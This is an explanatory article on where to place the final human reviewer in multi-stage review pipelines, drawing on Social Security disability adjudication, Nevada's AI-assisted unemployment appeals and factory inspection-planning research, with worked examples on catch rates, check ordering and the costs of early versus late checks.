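# Where to place the final human reviewer in a multi-stage review pipeline

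## What is a multi-stage review pipeline, and what can its last reviewer do?

A multi-stage review pipeline is a series of steps that a decision passes through before it takes effect. At each stage, a person or a machine produces, checks or changes the decision. A factory that inspects a part after each machining operation uses such a pipeline, as does a hospital where a second radiologist reads every scan. Public agencies that rule on benefit claims have long relied on layers of officials, and some now add software to those layers.

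Many of these pipelines place a person at or near the end. The final reviewer is the last person who can change or stop a decision before it takes effect, and gives the public someone to hold responsible. Where a person would prevent the most errors depends on what the reviewer has the power to do and what the earlier stages have already caught, so it may not be at the end.

### A disability claim, from draft to signature

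Disability benefits in the United States are a well-documented example of multi-stage review. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Social Security Administration (SSA) paid more than $200 billion to 18 million people through its disability system in fiscal year 2020. A successful claimant typically receives around $270,000 over a lifetime, so a wrong decision in either direction is expensive. A state agency decides first. A claimant who disagrees can ask for a reconsideration, then a hearing before an administrative law judge (an official who hears cases inside the SSA), and then a review by the SSA's Appeals Council. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) describes the same sequence. After the Appeals Council, the claimant can go to federal court.

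The hearing stage contains a smaller pipeline. After the hearing, the judge writes instructions, and a decision writer turns them into a draft. The writer can then run the draft through Insight, a program that extracts the findings from the text, compares them with the agency's records on the claimant and raises alerts on about 30 types of quality issue. One of its checks compares an age-related regulation cited in the draft with the claimant's date of birth. The writer deals with the alerts, and the draft goes back to the judge, who reviews and issues it.

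Nevada has arranged the work differently for appeals over unemployment benefits, with software writing the draft. A referee, the state employee who decides the appeal, first holds a hearing by video. Software built with Google then compares the transcript with relevant cases and law and produces a recommended decision for the referee to verify, as Route Fifty reported in *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The rollout took longer than planned because the tool wasn't accurate enough. In tests on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and sometimes failed to draw on all the documents, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The department's director told the outlet that his staff had fixed both faults. A careful referee can catch a wrong citation by looking it up, but the draft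 may contain no sign that the tool missed a document.

### Missing an error, flagging a correct item, and repairing

A check can fail by passing an item that is wrong, which is a miss, or by flagging an item that is right, which is a false alarm. Research on factory inspection uses older names, calling a false alarm a type I error and a miss a type II error (Rezaei-Malek, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2018). That paper, *A review on optimisation of part quality inspection planning*, found that a considerable number of published planning models assume inspectors make neither error, which it calls unrealistic.

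Users of Insight have reported both failures. Auditors surveyed SSA staff for the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019). One user described a decision with several legal errors that the software had not flagged, and another described a flag on a decision that complied with feedback from the agency's appeals office. Of the 274 respondents who had used Insight, 55 did not find its flags accurate. These responses are users' impressions and don't measure how often either failure occurs.

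Both terms depend on a standard for what counts as wrong, which is often unclear in practice. Insight flags breaches of policy and internal contradictions in the text, but it does not establish whether the claimant is able to work. A draft could clear every alert and still deny benefits to someone entitled to them, or contain a defective paragraph and still reach the right outcome. A reversal by a later reviewer does not prove the earlier decision wrong either, since Glaze and colleagues point out that the rate at which reviewers send decisions back partly reflects variation among the reviewers themselves. An agency that counts every reversal as an error will therefore include some cases in which the earlier stage was right.

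Flagging an error is also different from repairing it. According to Rezaei-Malek and colleagues, when an inspector finds a defective part, a factory can send it back to an earlier stage, repair it on the spot, replace it or scrap it. An agency has fewer choices because it owes every claimant an answer and cannot scrap the claim. Glaze and colleagues stress that Insight only flags errors. It does not decide any part of a decision or recommend a specific remedy, and staff see reminders to treat an alert as a starting point for their own analysis. The Social Security Administration (2024) says in an inventory of its AI systems that the purpose is to let adjudicators fix issues before the case moves forward.

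A check that finds nearly every error can still leave most of them in place if nobody downstream has the time or authority to act. Someone has to read the alert, believe it, locate the fault and correct it without breaking something else. This can also take extra time. One user told the auditors that most of Insight's feedback arrived after the case was complete, so acting on it meant rewriting part of the decision.

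### Gate, editor, arbiter

Reviewers differ in what they may do with an item. A gate passes or rejects it, an editor can rewrite it, and an arbiter settles disagreements between earlier stages. Each of these powers can introduce errors.

A gate can introduce a new error by blocking a correct decision. In the SSA's appeals office, analysts recommend what to do with a judge's decision, and an adjudicator acts as a gate who can return the case to the analyst for more work. The SSA Office of the Inspector General reported that in the first five months after all analysts gained access to the Insight software, adjudicators returned 21.5 percent of the cases from analysts who did not use it and 12.6 percent of the cases from those who did. Analysts chose for themselves whether to use the software, so part of the gap may come from who chose it. It is unknown how many of the returned cases were sound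 to begin with, but returning a sound case made the claimant wait longer for no benefit. Such delays matter in a system where nearly 110,000 applicants died between 2008 and 2019 before they received a final decision, according to a government count cited by Glaze and colleagues.

An editor can change a draft without sending it back, which saves time but also lets them do harm more directly, by making a right decision wrong or replacing one mistake with another. If the incoming drafts are good enough, an editor can do more harm than good. Nevada's referees appear to have this power, since *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) describes them as approving or editing the machine's draft. Engadget, in *Nevada will use Google AI to process a backlog of unemployment cases*, described something closer to a gate, with an employee who reviews the ruling for mistakes and decides whether to honor it. The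 difference matters to claimants because a referee who can only refuse a bad ruling cannot replace it with a good one.

An arbiter can pick the wrong side. Suppose an SSA judge correctly awards benefits, and an analyst in the appeals office recommends reversing the award. If the appeals judge who reads both finds the analyst more persuasive, the judge overturns a correct decision. An arbiter in the strict sense also sees only the cases where earlier stages disagree and so, unlike a gate or an editor, can't catch an error those stages share.

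Real reviewing jobs combine these powers. The Appeals Council, for example, can decline to review a case, send it back to the judge, or issue its own decision. Which of the three errors it risks depends on which of these it does. Readers can't tell from a title such as "reviewer" or a phrase such as "human sign-off" which powers the reviewer has.

### Three meanings of "last"

"The last reviewer" can mean the one after whom nobody looks at the decision, the one whose judgment nobody else may overrule, or the one who sees every earlier opinion before judging. The same person often fits one of these descriptions but not another.

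Nevada's referees keep full authority and accountability for the final decision in every case, according to Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), which was written to win an award. The same referee hears the parties at the start, before the software processes anything, and sees its recommendation before signing the decision at the end. A claimant can then go to a district court, but reviewing the case later doesn't give the court more authority over the decision. Under a rule quoted in *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk*, the court "cannot substitute its own judgment" for the referee's.

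Whether an SSA judge is the final reviewer varies from case to case. Since fiscal year 2011, a quality division has examined a random sample of favorable decisions after the judge issues them and before the agency pays. It can affirm, modify or reverse a decision, or return it to a judge. The sample was 1.6 percent of favorable decisions in fiscal years 2014 and 2015. A claimant who has won in full has little reason to appeal, so the judge was the final reviewer for nearly all full awards. A claimant who has lost may well appeal to the Appeals Council. Judges are therefore the final reviewer more often for awards than for denials, and a wrong award has fewer chances of being corrected than a wrong denial.

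A reviewer can come after earlier reviewers and have the authority to overrule them without seeing their answers. At the time of the 2019 audit, the hearings office required decision writers to use Insight on fully favorable decisions, and eight survey respondents remarked that judges should use it too. A judge could evidently sign a draft without having looked at the alerts that had shaped it. In another project, the agency's appeals office built a model to estimate which pending claims would probably succeed, and moved those claims up the queue. The adjudicators worked after the model and could overrule it, but they judged blind, meaning that staff withheld the estimates from them to avoid prejudicing the outcome. Officials said the model marked about 10 percent of cases as likely awards, when the usual rate of fully favorable decisions was 2.5 to 3 percent.

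Software can also run after the person has signed. That person is still the final reviewer, because the term covers only people, but is no longer in the last stage.

### Ten thousand decisions

An example pipeline has one automated check and one human reviewer. It handles 10,000 decisions, of which 1,000 are wrong when they arrive. These figures are invented, but their scale is plausible. Nevada at one point had a backlog of more than 10,000 appeals, as Engadget reported, and its contract with Google set a success rate of 90 percent, as judged by state workers. A tool that only just met that standard would get 1,000 of 10,000 rulings wrong in those workers' judgment. Error rates near 10 percent also occur elsewhere in public benefits. USDA (2026) put the payment error rate in the federal food-assistance program at 10.62 percent for fiscal year 2025, although that figure measures overpayments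 and underpayments, not the share of wrong decisions.

Unlike a real agency, we know the truth about every decision in this example. Each rate below is for a check working alone on all 10,000 decisions.

| Measure | Definition | Automated check | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of wrong items among those a reviewer sees | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) |
| Catch rate | Share of wrong items reaching a check that the check flags | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
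| False alarm rate | Share of right items reaching a check that the check flags as wrong | 450 of 9,000 (5%) | 180 of 9,000 (2%) |
| Repair rate (*r*) | Share of wrong items reaching a stage that leave it right | none: it only flags | 720 of 1,000 (72%) |
| Damage rate (*h*) | Share of right items reaching a stage that leave it wrong | none: it only flags | 90 of 9,000 (1%) |

The last two rows apply when the reviewer is an editor, and they follow from the rows above once we know how well the reviewer edits. Suppose the reviewer rewrites only the items they flagged, correcting nine in ten of the 800 wrong decisions and spoiling half of the 180 right ones. Then *r* = 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 and *h* = 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01. A reviewer working alone would leave 370 remaining errors, meaning wrong items still in the output after the last stage. Of these, the reviewer would have failed to repair 280 and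 created 90.

Precision, the share of a check's flags that are correct, differs from all of these rates, but it is the figure agencies often have. The automated check raises 1,150 flags, 700 of them correct, so its precision is 61 percent. An internal SSA study found that Insight's precision was above 86 percent for two of its quality flags. That is a good result for anyone who has to act on the flags, but it doesn't measure how many errors the software missed. A check that flagged only 100 of the 1,000 wrong decisions, along with 16 right ones, would also have 86 percent precision, with a catch rate of 10 percent.

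Prevalence is the only measure in the table that depends on where the reviewer is placed. If the reviewer sees all 10,000 decisions, prevalence is 10 percent. Nevada's department expects human review to take 10 to 30 minutes a case, so reviewing them all would take between about 1,700 and 5,000 hours. If the automated check runs first and passes on only the decisions it flags, the reviewer receives 1,150 decisions, of which 61 percent are wrong. If the reviewer instead receives only the decisions the check did not flag, 300 of the 8,850 are wrong, a prevalence of 3.4 percent.

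## Does the order of checks matter if each works independently?

Swapping the automated check and the human reviewer does not change the number of errors that get through, as long as both only flag items and each works the same way in either position. The order does affect the cost of checking and how many errors each check is credited with catching.

### The same errors get through

This example uses the same 10,000 decisions, 1,000 of them wrong, but the machine is better and the reviewer weaker than before. The machine now catches 80 percent of wrong decisions and the reviewer catches 60 percent. If either one flags a decision, it stops there and never reaches the next check. The two miss errors independently, so the reviewer is as likely to catch a wrong decision the machine missed as any other wrong decision.

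If the machine goes first, it stops 800 of the 1,000 wrong decisions and passes 200. The reviewer catches 60 percent of those, or 120, and 80 get through. If the reviewer goes first, they stop 600 and pass 400. The machine then catches 80 percent of those, or 320, and again 80 get through.

The general formula multiplies the starting errors by the share that each check misses. With *E* wrong decisions at the start and checks whose catch rates are *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on up to *d*ₙ:

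remaining errors = *E* × (1 − *d*₁) × (1 − *d*₂) × … × (1 − *d*ₙ)

In the example, 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 80 errors remain. A product is the same in any order, so adding a third check that caught half of the errors reaching it would leave 40, whether it came first, second or last.

Kothari, Thoppanahalli Chandramouli and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation*, apply the same formula to pipelines that label data for training AI models. In these pipelines, a model proposes labels, a human annotator corrects them, and a second person reviews the result. They compare adding one extra check before the annotator, between the annotator and the reviewer, or after the reviewer. If the extra check has the same catch rate in all three places, the final error rate is the same too. The paper argues for checking early,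 so its argument must depend on cost or on catch rates that differ between stages. Kothari and colleagues ran no experiments. The result follows from their assumptions, but the assumptions themselves need testing.

The number of false alarms doesn't depend on order either, when a single flag stops an item. Suppose the machine still flags 5 percent of right decisions and the reviewer flags 2 percent. With the machine first, it stops 450 of the 9,000 right decisions and the reviewer stops 171 of the remaining 8,550. With the reviewer first, the reviewer stops 180 and the machine stops 441 of the remaining 8,820. Both orders block 621 right decisions.

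### A reviewer's tally depends on position

Sorting the 1,000 wrong decisions by which check would catch them shows why the order makes no difference to the errors that remain.

| | Reviewer would catch | Reviewer would miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine would catch** | 480 | 320 |
| **Machine would miss** | 120 | 80 |

Only the 80 that both checks would miss get through. Changing the order changes which check stops the 480 that both would catch, because the first one stops them all.

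The order doesn't matter, even if the checks aren't independent, because each check reaches the same verdict on a decision whether it runs first or second. If the two checks tended to miss the same errors, the bottom right cell of the table would hold more than 80, but those errors would still get through in either order. Independence only lets us calculate the number in that cell from the two catch rates.

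The credit for those 480 errors has a large effect on the figures an agency would collect.

| | Machine first | Reviewer first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions the machine stops | 800 | 320 |
| Wrong decisions the reviewer stops | 120 | 600 |
| Right decisions the machine stops | 450 | 441 |
| Right decisions the reviewer stops | 171 | 180 |
| Share of the reviewer's flags that are correct | 41% | 77% |
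| Remaining errors | 80 | 80 |

Moving the reviewer from first to second cuts the number of errors they catch from 600 to 120 and the precision of their flags from 77 to 41 percent. The reviewer is as skilled as before and still catches 60 percent of the errors that reach them. Without them, 200 errors would get through instead of 80. A manager who saw only the drop in catches and precision might wrongly conclude that the reviewer had become careless, or that the machine had made them unnecessary. But calculating the 60 percent requires knowing how many errors reached the reviewer, which agencies rarely know.

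The lower return rate for cases from Social Security analysts who used the Insight software could be misread in a similar way. If the software helped analysts fix faults before passing cases on, the adjudicators would have had fewer faults to find and would have returned a smaller share of cases, even if they read every case with the same care.

### What order does change is the cost

Running a cheap check first can save money, because the expensive check never has to examine the items that the cheap one stops. Factories face this problem when an item must pass several tests and a single failure rejects it. Grieshop (1972), in *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model*, traces the theory to a formula that Price published in 1959 for the expected cost per item:

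*C* = *C*₁ + *P*₁*C*₂ + *P*₁*P*₂*C*₃ + …

*C*₁ is the cost of running the first test on one item, *P*₁ is the probability that an item passes it, and so on. The factory pays for the third test only when an item has passed the first two. Price proposed finding the cheapest order by calculating this sum for every possible order, which means 3,628,800 sums for ten tests.

Mitten proved in 1960 that a much quicker method finds the best order. It divides each test's cost per item by the probability that the test stops an item, then orders the tests from the lowest ratio to the highest. In *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021), Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues credit Boothroyd and Kadane with finding the same rule independently.

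To prove this for two checks, suppose check A costs *x* per item and stops a share *s* of items, while check B costs *y* and stops a share *t*. Running A first costs *x* + (1 − *s*)*y* per item, and running B first costs *y* + (1 − *t*)*x*. The first sum is smaller when *tx* < *sy*, or *x*/*s* < *y*/*t*. For a longer series, Agnetis and colleagues apply the same comparison to neighboring tests, swapping any pair whose ratios are in the wrong order. No swap raises the expected cost, and repeating the swaps puts the whole series in order of increasing ratio.

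The ratio is a check's cost per item it stops. Ignoring false alarms for now, suppose the machine costs $0.10 per decision and the reviewer costs $5. The machine stops 8 percent of all decisions, at $1.25 per stop. The reviewer would stop 6 percent if they saw every decision, at about $83 per stop, so the machine should go first. Running the machine on all 10,000 decisions costs $1,000, and having the reviewer read the 9,200 that pass costs $46,000, for a total of $47,000. With the reviewer first, the review costs $50,000 and running the machine on the 9,400 that pass costs $940, for a total of $50,940.

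This is a saving of less than 8 percent, even though the machine is 50 times cheaper and catches more errors. The saving is small because most decisions are right, and the machine can shorten the reviewer's queue only by stopping decisions. Even a machine that caught every error without a false alarm would leave the reviewer 9,000 of the 10,000 decisions to read. If half of the decisions were wrong, the machine would stop 4,000 of them, and putting it first would save 39 percent.

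Including false alarms increases the saving from $3,940 to $6,172, but almost all of the extra saving comes from 450 correct decisions that the machine wrongly stops before the reviewer reads them. Mitten's ratio counts every stop equally, so a $0.10 machine that flagged 8 percent of decisions at random would have the same ratio of $1.25 and would also go first. The rule can be used to decide which of two checks to run first, but not whether either is worth running. Someone also has to deal with the decisions that the machine stops. Kothari and colleagues warn that false positives from an early check can raise costs by triggering unnecessary rework.

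Simpler rules, such as starting with the cheapest check or with the one that stops the most items, can give the wrong order. A $1 check that stops 1 percent of items and a $50 check that stops half of them both cost $100 per stop. A $4 check that stops 20 percent costs only $20 per stop and should go before both, though it is neither the cheapest nor the most likely to stop an item. The same ordering problem arises in searches that end at the first success. *A Least Cost Searching Sequence*, by Lazorick and Minder, examines it for a university library where finding the information needed to order one book cost $0.73 and the searching had become a bottleneck.

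### When the cost rule fails

Mitten's rule requires knowing how often each check stops an item. *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) calls the need for precise probabilities a significant drawback of models like this, and looks for orders that keep the worst-case cost low when each probability could lie anywhere within a range. In the running example, a rough estimate is enough, because putting the reviewer first would be cheaper only if the machine stopped fewer than 12 of the 10,000 decisions. Precise figures matter more when the two checks have similar ratios, as two human reviewers on the same pay might, but the wrong order also costs less in that case.

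The rule also assumes that flagged items leave the queue. If someone corrects each flagged decision and sends it on to the next check, both checks examine all 10,000 decisions and cost $51,000 in either order, plus the cost of the corrections. In *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*, Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar adapt the rule for factories that allow a limited number of reworks. Their version uses the probability that a test ends the process for an item because the item fails outright, fails after rework, or uses up its allowed reworks. An agency that owes every claimant an answer would therefore save less by ordering its checks well than a factory that can scrap a bad part.

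Running both checks at the same time also costs $51,000, because neither check reduces the other's workload. Agnetis and colleagues show that, in their model, the only reason to do this is to meet a deadline. That could be a good enough reason when a claimant is waiting for a benefit.

"Independent" has a stricter meaning in the rule than in the product formula. Knowing the result of one check must not help predict the result of the next, and the two checks in the example don't meet this condition. Leaving false alarms aside, the reviewer flags 6 percent of decisions when going first but 1.3 percent (120 of 9,200) when going second, because the machine has already removed most of the wrong ones. With two checks this doesn't affect the choice of order, since the cost of each order depends only on how many items the first check stops. With three or more it can, because the first check changes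 how many items the others will stop.

Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, reports that finding the cheapest order is NP-complete when tests depend on one another or when some tests must wait for others. No known method solves every large case quickly, but most review pipelines are small enough that this doesn't matter. Four checks have only 24 possible orders, so an agency with records of which checks flag which items could compare all 24, as Price proposed.

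### When one approval is enough

So far, a decision has needed approval from both checks. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared this arrangement, which they call a hierarchy, with a polyarchy, in which one approval is enough. They studied how organizations choose projects when people sometimes reject good ones and accept bad ones. The organization's structure affects how these mistakes combine.

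A hierarchy lets fewer bad items through because every evaluator has to approve an item, while a polyarchy blocks fewer good items because one approval is enough. If two evaluators each independently approve an item with probability *p*, it passes a hierarchy with probability *p*² and a polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². The second probability is higher unless *p* is 0 or 1, so moving from a hierarchy to a polyarchy lets through more good items and more bad ones.

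In the running example, the hierarchy lets 80 wrong decisions through and blocks 621 right ones. Under a polyarchy, a decision is blocked only if the machine and the reviewer both flag it. That happens to 480 of the 1,000 wrong decisions and 9 of the 9,000 right ones, so 520 wrong decisions get through. The hierarchy stops 440 more wrong decisions but also blocks 612 more right ones. The hierarchy is better if letting a wrong decision through does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as blocking a right one.

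That threshold depends heavily on how many of the incoming decisions are wrong. If only 100 of the 10,000 were wrong, the hierarchy would block 44 more wrong decisions and about 673 more right ones. It would then be justified only if letting a wrong decision through were at least about 15 times as harmful as blocking a right one. Requiring every stage to approve makes the most sense when errors are common or very harmful, and when blocking a right decision does little damage. A polyarchy suits the opposite conditions.

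The American disability system works somewhat like a polyarchy for claimants, since one favorable decision at any level of appeal is usually enough to get paid. This protects people from wrongful denials but creates more chances for wrongful awards. Only the small sample of awards reviewed before payment needs a second approval.

Sah and Stiglitz's *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) adds committees, which fall between the two extremes and let the organization choose how much agreement to require. A three-person panel that needs two approvals would let through fewer bad items than a polyarchy of the same people, and block fewer good ones than a hierarchy. The paper also weighs the gains from more evaluation against its cost.

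The order of checks doesn't affect the errors in a polyarchy either, but it has a much larger effect on the cost. Ünlüyurt's rule for this case is to divide each check's cost by its probability of approving an item and again start with the lowest result. If the machine goes first, it approves 8,750 decisions and the reviewer reads only the other 1,250, for a total of $7,250. Putting the reviewer first raises the total to $50,078. The machine-first order is cheaper because no person reads the decisions the machine approves, 200 of which are wrong.

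### Assumptions that real pipelines break

Two checks often miss the same errors, for example because both rely on a file that is missing a document. More than 80 errors then get through, whichever check runs first. The order does matter when certain other assumptions fail. A reviewer who can rewrite decisions may add errors, and a machine check that ran earlier can't catch them. The product formula also assumes that every error is present before the first check, but in practice new ones can enter between checks.

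A check may also catch more errors in one position than in another. Kothari and colleagues give the example of measuring whether two annotators agree, which can't be done until both have finished. They know of no study that has measured how the catch rate of a check in a labeling pipeline changes from stage to stage. Position also affects how often a human reviewer sees an error. If the machine goes first, 200 of the 8,750 decisions that reach the reviewer are wrong, or 2.3 percent, compared with 10 percent if the reviewer goes first. The calculation that leaves 80 errors in both cases assumes that the reviewer will still catch 60 percent of the errors when almost all the decisions are correct.

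## When is it better to check early than at the end?

An early check is better when most errors already exist by that point and fixing them later takes much more work. A late check is better when errors keep entering along the way, or when faults show only in the finished item. In the previous example, the order of the checks didn't affect how many errors got through, because every error was there from the start and each check caught the same share wherever it ran. A pipeline that builds something in stages often meets neither condition.

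### What an early check saves

A factory that inspects only finished products may discover a fault from the first operation. Rezaei-Malek and colleagues point out that it would then have to repeat all the production stages. Inspecting after every operation avoids this waste, but the extra staff, equipment and interruptions can cost more than catching faults early saves. *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies* (Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding, 2006) describes the same trade-off for scrap, where throwing away a half-made part usually costs less than throwing away a finished one.

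Catching an error early can also save work in an office. A decision writer who notices a wrong date of birth before drafting only has to correct one field, but if the judge notices it in the finished draft, someone may have to redo the analysis that relied on the claimant's age.

Errors can also spread to later stages and become harder to see. *meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) describes software that uses a language model to produce systematic reviews, which gather and combine the research on a medical question. If the software wrongly excludes a relevant trial during screening, every later stage works without it. The finished manuscript may look complete, so a reviewer at the end would have to go back to the search results to find what was missing.

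Some steps are also hard or impossible to reverse. An agency may struggle to recover money it has already paid out, and a surgeon can't put back a healthy organ. A reviewer has to check the decision before such a step, even if they could learn much more afterward.

Early checks also make it easier to find the cause of an error. If a part fails inspection straight after drilling, the drill is a likely cause, whereas a fault found in the finished product could have come from any operation. Mandroli and colleagues stress that removing defective products does not improve the process that made them. An agency that corrects the same mistake in every final draft might have been able to prevent it by fixing a template once.

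### What only a late check can see

Unlike an early check, a late check can in principle catch errors from any stage, including those that someone introduced while correcting an earlier error. It can also catch mismatches between parts, such as a payment record that shows a different amount from the one promised in a letter.

The paper on labeling pipelines from the previous section, *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines*, sets out what a check can examine at each of three points:

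| Check point | What the check can examine | Work already spent |
|---|---|---|
| Before annotation | The machine's proposed labels and its confidence in them | None by people |
| After annotation | Human labels, and how they differ from the machine's | Annotation |
| After review | The full history, including the reviewer's decisions | Annotation and review |

Checking before annotation can reveal that the machine found suspiciously few objects in a crowded street, but not that an annotator later deleted a correct label. Checking after review could reveal both errors, but by then the company has paid for all the human work. More records are also available at that point, but they help only if the person or program doing the last check has time to go through them.

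### When is a late check worth the extra cost?

Suppose a pipeline handles 1,000 items, 50 of which are wrong from the start. Checking each item costs $2, every repair works, and there are no false alarms. An early check catches 80 percent of the wrong items, and each repair costs $10. A late check catches 90 percent because more of the record is visible, but each repair costs $60.

The early check costs $2,000, and repairing 40 items adds $400, for a total of $2,400. Ten errors escape. The late check also costs $2,000, but repairing 45 items adds $2,700, for a total of $4,700. Five errors escape. The late check costs $2,300 more and stops five more errors, so the early check is better if an escaped error costs less than $460.

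A pipeline could also use both checks. If the late check catches 90 percent of the ten errors that the early one missed, one error escapes and the total is $4,940. That is only $240 more than the late check alone, because the early check already made most of the repairs at the lower price. At these prices, the late check alone is never the cheapest choice. Using neither check is cheapest if an escaped error costs less than $60, the early check alone is cheapest between $60 and about $282, and using both is cheapest above that.

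The answer changes if some errors appear after the early check. Suppose only 25 of the 50 errors exist when the early check runs, and the other 25 appear between the two checks.

| | Early only | Late only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All 50 errors present at the start** | | | |
| Total cost | $2,400 | $4,700 | $4,940 |
| Errors that escape | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| **25 at the start, 25 added later** | | | |
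| Total cost | $2,200 | $4,700 | $5,820 |
| Errors that escape | 30 | 5 | 3 |

Now the early check alone is never the cheapest choice. Checking nothing is cheapest if an escaped error costs less than about $104, the late check alone is cheapest from there up to $560, and running both is cheapest above that. The cheapest choice has changed even though both checks are as effective as before, so an agency deciding where to place a check needs to know at which stage its errors arise, as well as how many there are.

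In both versions, expensive errors are a reason to check twice. A wrong decision about a disability award worth around $270,000 would justify both checks many times over, even if each check cost $100 instead of $2.

### How factory planners choose where to inspect

Researchers have studied the general form of this problem since the 1960s. Each operation on a production line may add defects, and the planner must choose which operations to follow with an inspection. Ten operations allow 1,024 combinations of inspection points, and Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono (2011) calculate in *Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems* that 21 operations allow more than two million.

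The most popular way to avoid comparing them all is dynamic programming, which works backward from the end of the line. The planner first finds the cheapest choice at the last operation for each level of quality that might reach it, then uses those costs to find the cheapest choice at the operation before, and so on back to the start. This suits the problem because a check's value depends on what happens to the item later.

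Lindsay and Bishop's *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (1964) used this method for a line in which inspectors make no mistakes and the factory scraps every defective item they find. Each operation produces defects at a constant rate, and the planner may inspect any fraction of the items at each point. The planner wants to minimize the cost of inspection and scrap while either keeping quality at a set level or paying a fixed price for each defect that gets out. Lindsay and Bishop showed that the cheapest plan lies at a corner of the range of possible plans, so the planner can ignore most of the plans in between.

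When each escaped defect has a fixed cost, it is generally best to inspect either every item at a given point or none. If nothing distinguishes one item from the next, each inspection costs the same and has the same chance of finding a defect, so if one item is worth inspecting, all of them are.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave managers an all-or-none rule for inspecting incoming parts. Let *p* be the average share of parts that are defective, *k*₁ the cost of inspecting one part, and *k*₂ the cost of dismantling, repairing and retesting a product that fails because of a bad part. The factory should inspect every part if *p* is greater than *k*₁/*k*₂, and none if *p* is smaller. If inspection costs $2 and a late repair costs $60, the threshold is 3.3 percent, so a factory with a 5 percent defect rate should inspect every part.

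That ratio assumes that the early inspection finds every bad part. In the worked example, the early check finds 80 percent, and each repair still costs $10. The check therefore saves an average of 0.8 × ($60 − $10) = $40 for each wrong item that reaches it, provided that a later test would otherwise have found the error. The threshold rises to $2/$40, or 5 percent, which equals the error rate in the example, so the early check now only breaks even.

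The rule also needs a fairly steady error rate. If the rate drifts back and forth across the threshold, the factory has to keep sampling to know which side the rate is on. If some items are known to differ from others, such as those from a supplier with a poor record, the rule can lead to different choices for different groups.

### What changes when inspectors make mistakes

Mandroli and colleagues classify 58 papers on inspection planning, 32 of which assume perfect inspection. Eppen and Hurst dropped that assumption in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (1974). In their model, inspectors can reject good items as well as pass bad ones, and the factory removes every rejected item. At each stage, a single cutoff usually separates the conditions in which it's cheaper to inspect from those in which it's cheaper not to. Eppen and Hurst found exceptions,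 so a planner can't assume that such a cutoff exists.

Ballou and Pazer's *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* (1982) examined how much the size and consistency of inspectors' errors matter. They modeled a line with any number of stages and measured the cost per good unit that the customer accepts. Some inspectors in the model had known, constant error rates, while others performed erratically. Under certain conditions, the level of the constant error rates significantly affected how many inspection stations to use and where to put them. The amount of variation in performance made little difference.

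This suggests that an agency planning a review stage should measure reviewers' average error rates before considering how much their performance varies. But the model includes only financial costs. Two claimants with the same case have a right to the same answer, and inconsistent reviewers may give them different ones even when the average cost is acceptable.

Raz and Kaspi combined this problem with the ordering problem from the previous section in *Location and sequencing of imperfect inspection operations in serial multi-stage production systems* (1991). Combining them matters because moving a check changes how many errors reach it, which can change the best order. Their model includes several kinds of inspection and several ways of dealing with rejected items, and it allows for errors in production, inspection and repair. They first use a quick method to find a workable plan, then search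 systematically, discarding groups of plans that can't beat it. They illustrate this with one numerical example, so the paper offers a way to calculate where inspections should go on a particular line, not a general rule about where they belong.

Mandroli and colleagues note that this research doesn't distinguish between human inspectors and machines, because these models represent both by the same kinds of numbers, such as error rates. A planner can use the models to decide where to put a check with a given catch rate, but not to predict how moving a human reviewer will change their catch rate.

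Another common assumption in the models is that customers judge quality perfectly, so every defect that leaves the factory is discovered. This is reasonable for a car that doesn't start, but someone who receives a benefit by mistake may not know it, and has little reason to report it if they do. An agency that counts only complaints will therefore underestimate how many errors get past its checks, and will tend to check too little.

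### Do rules of thumb work?

Managers who can't build a model often rely on rules of thumb that follow from the case for early checks, such as inspecting before an operation that is expensive or would cover up a defect. In *Location of Quality Inspection Stations*, Peters and Williams (1984) tested five of the rules that others had proposed and reported that nobody had previously examined how well each one worked.

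For each rule, they identified the condition that was supposed to make it work. For example, a rule about expensive operations should work best when costs differ a lot between operations. They then ran experiments to test whether each rule's performance depended on its condition, and for several of the five rules it didn't. Constraints on the production process also affected how well the rules worked.

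The experiments show that a plausible reason for a rule isn't enough to know when it will help, though a rule can perform well even if the usual explanation for it is wrong. Saxena and colleagues reached a similar result in a 1990 simulation that judged placement rules by how quickly the line finished its jobs. According to Shetwan and colleagues, inspection time had the most influence on which rule to choose. A review office with a long backlog might therefore need a different rule from one with spare staff, even if both make the same errors.

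Most review pipelines are short enough that you can compare every combination of check points instead, as with the order of checks. Five possible check points give only 32 combinations.

### How much more does a late fix cost?

The early check was the better choice in the worked example largely because a late repair cost six times as much as an early one. If a late repair costs *R* dollars and everything else stays the same, the late check is better when an escaped error costs more than 9*R* − 80 dollars. At *R* = $60, that threshold is $460. If late repairs cost $10, the same as early ones, the threshold falls to $10, and the late check's better catch rate would make it the obvious choice. If late repairs cost 100 times as much as early ones, the threshold rises to $8,920.

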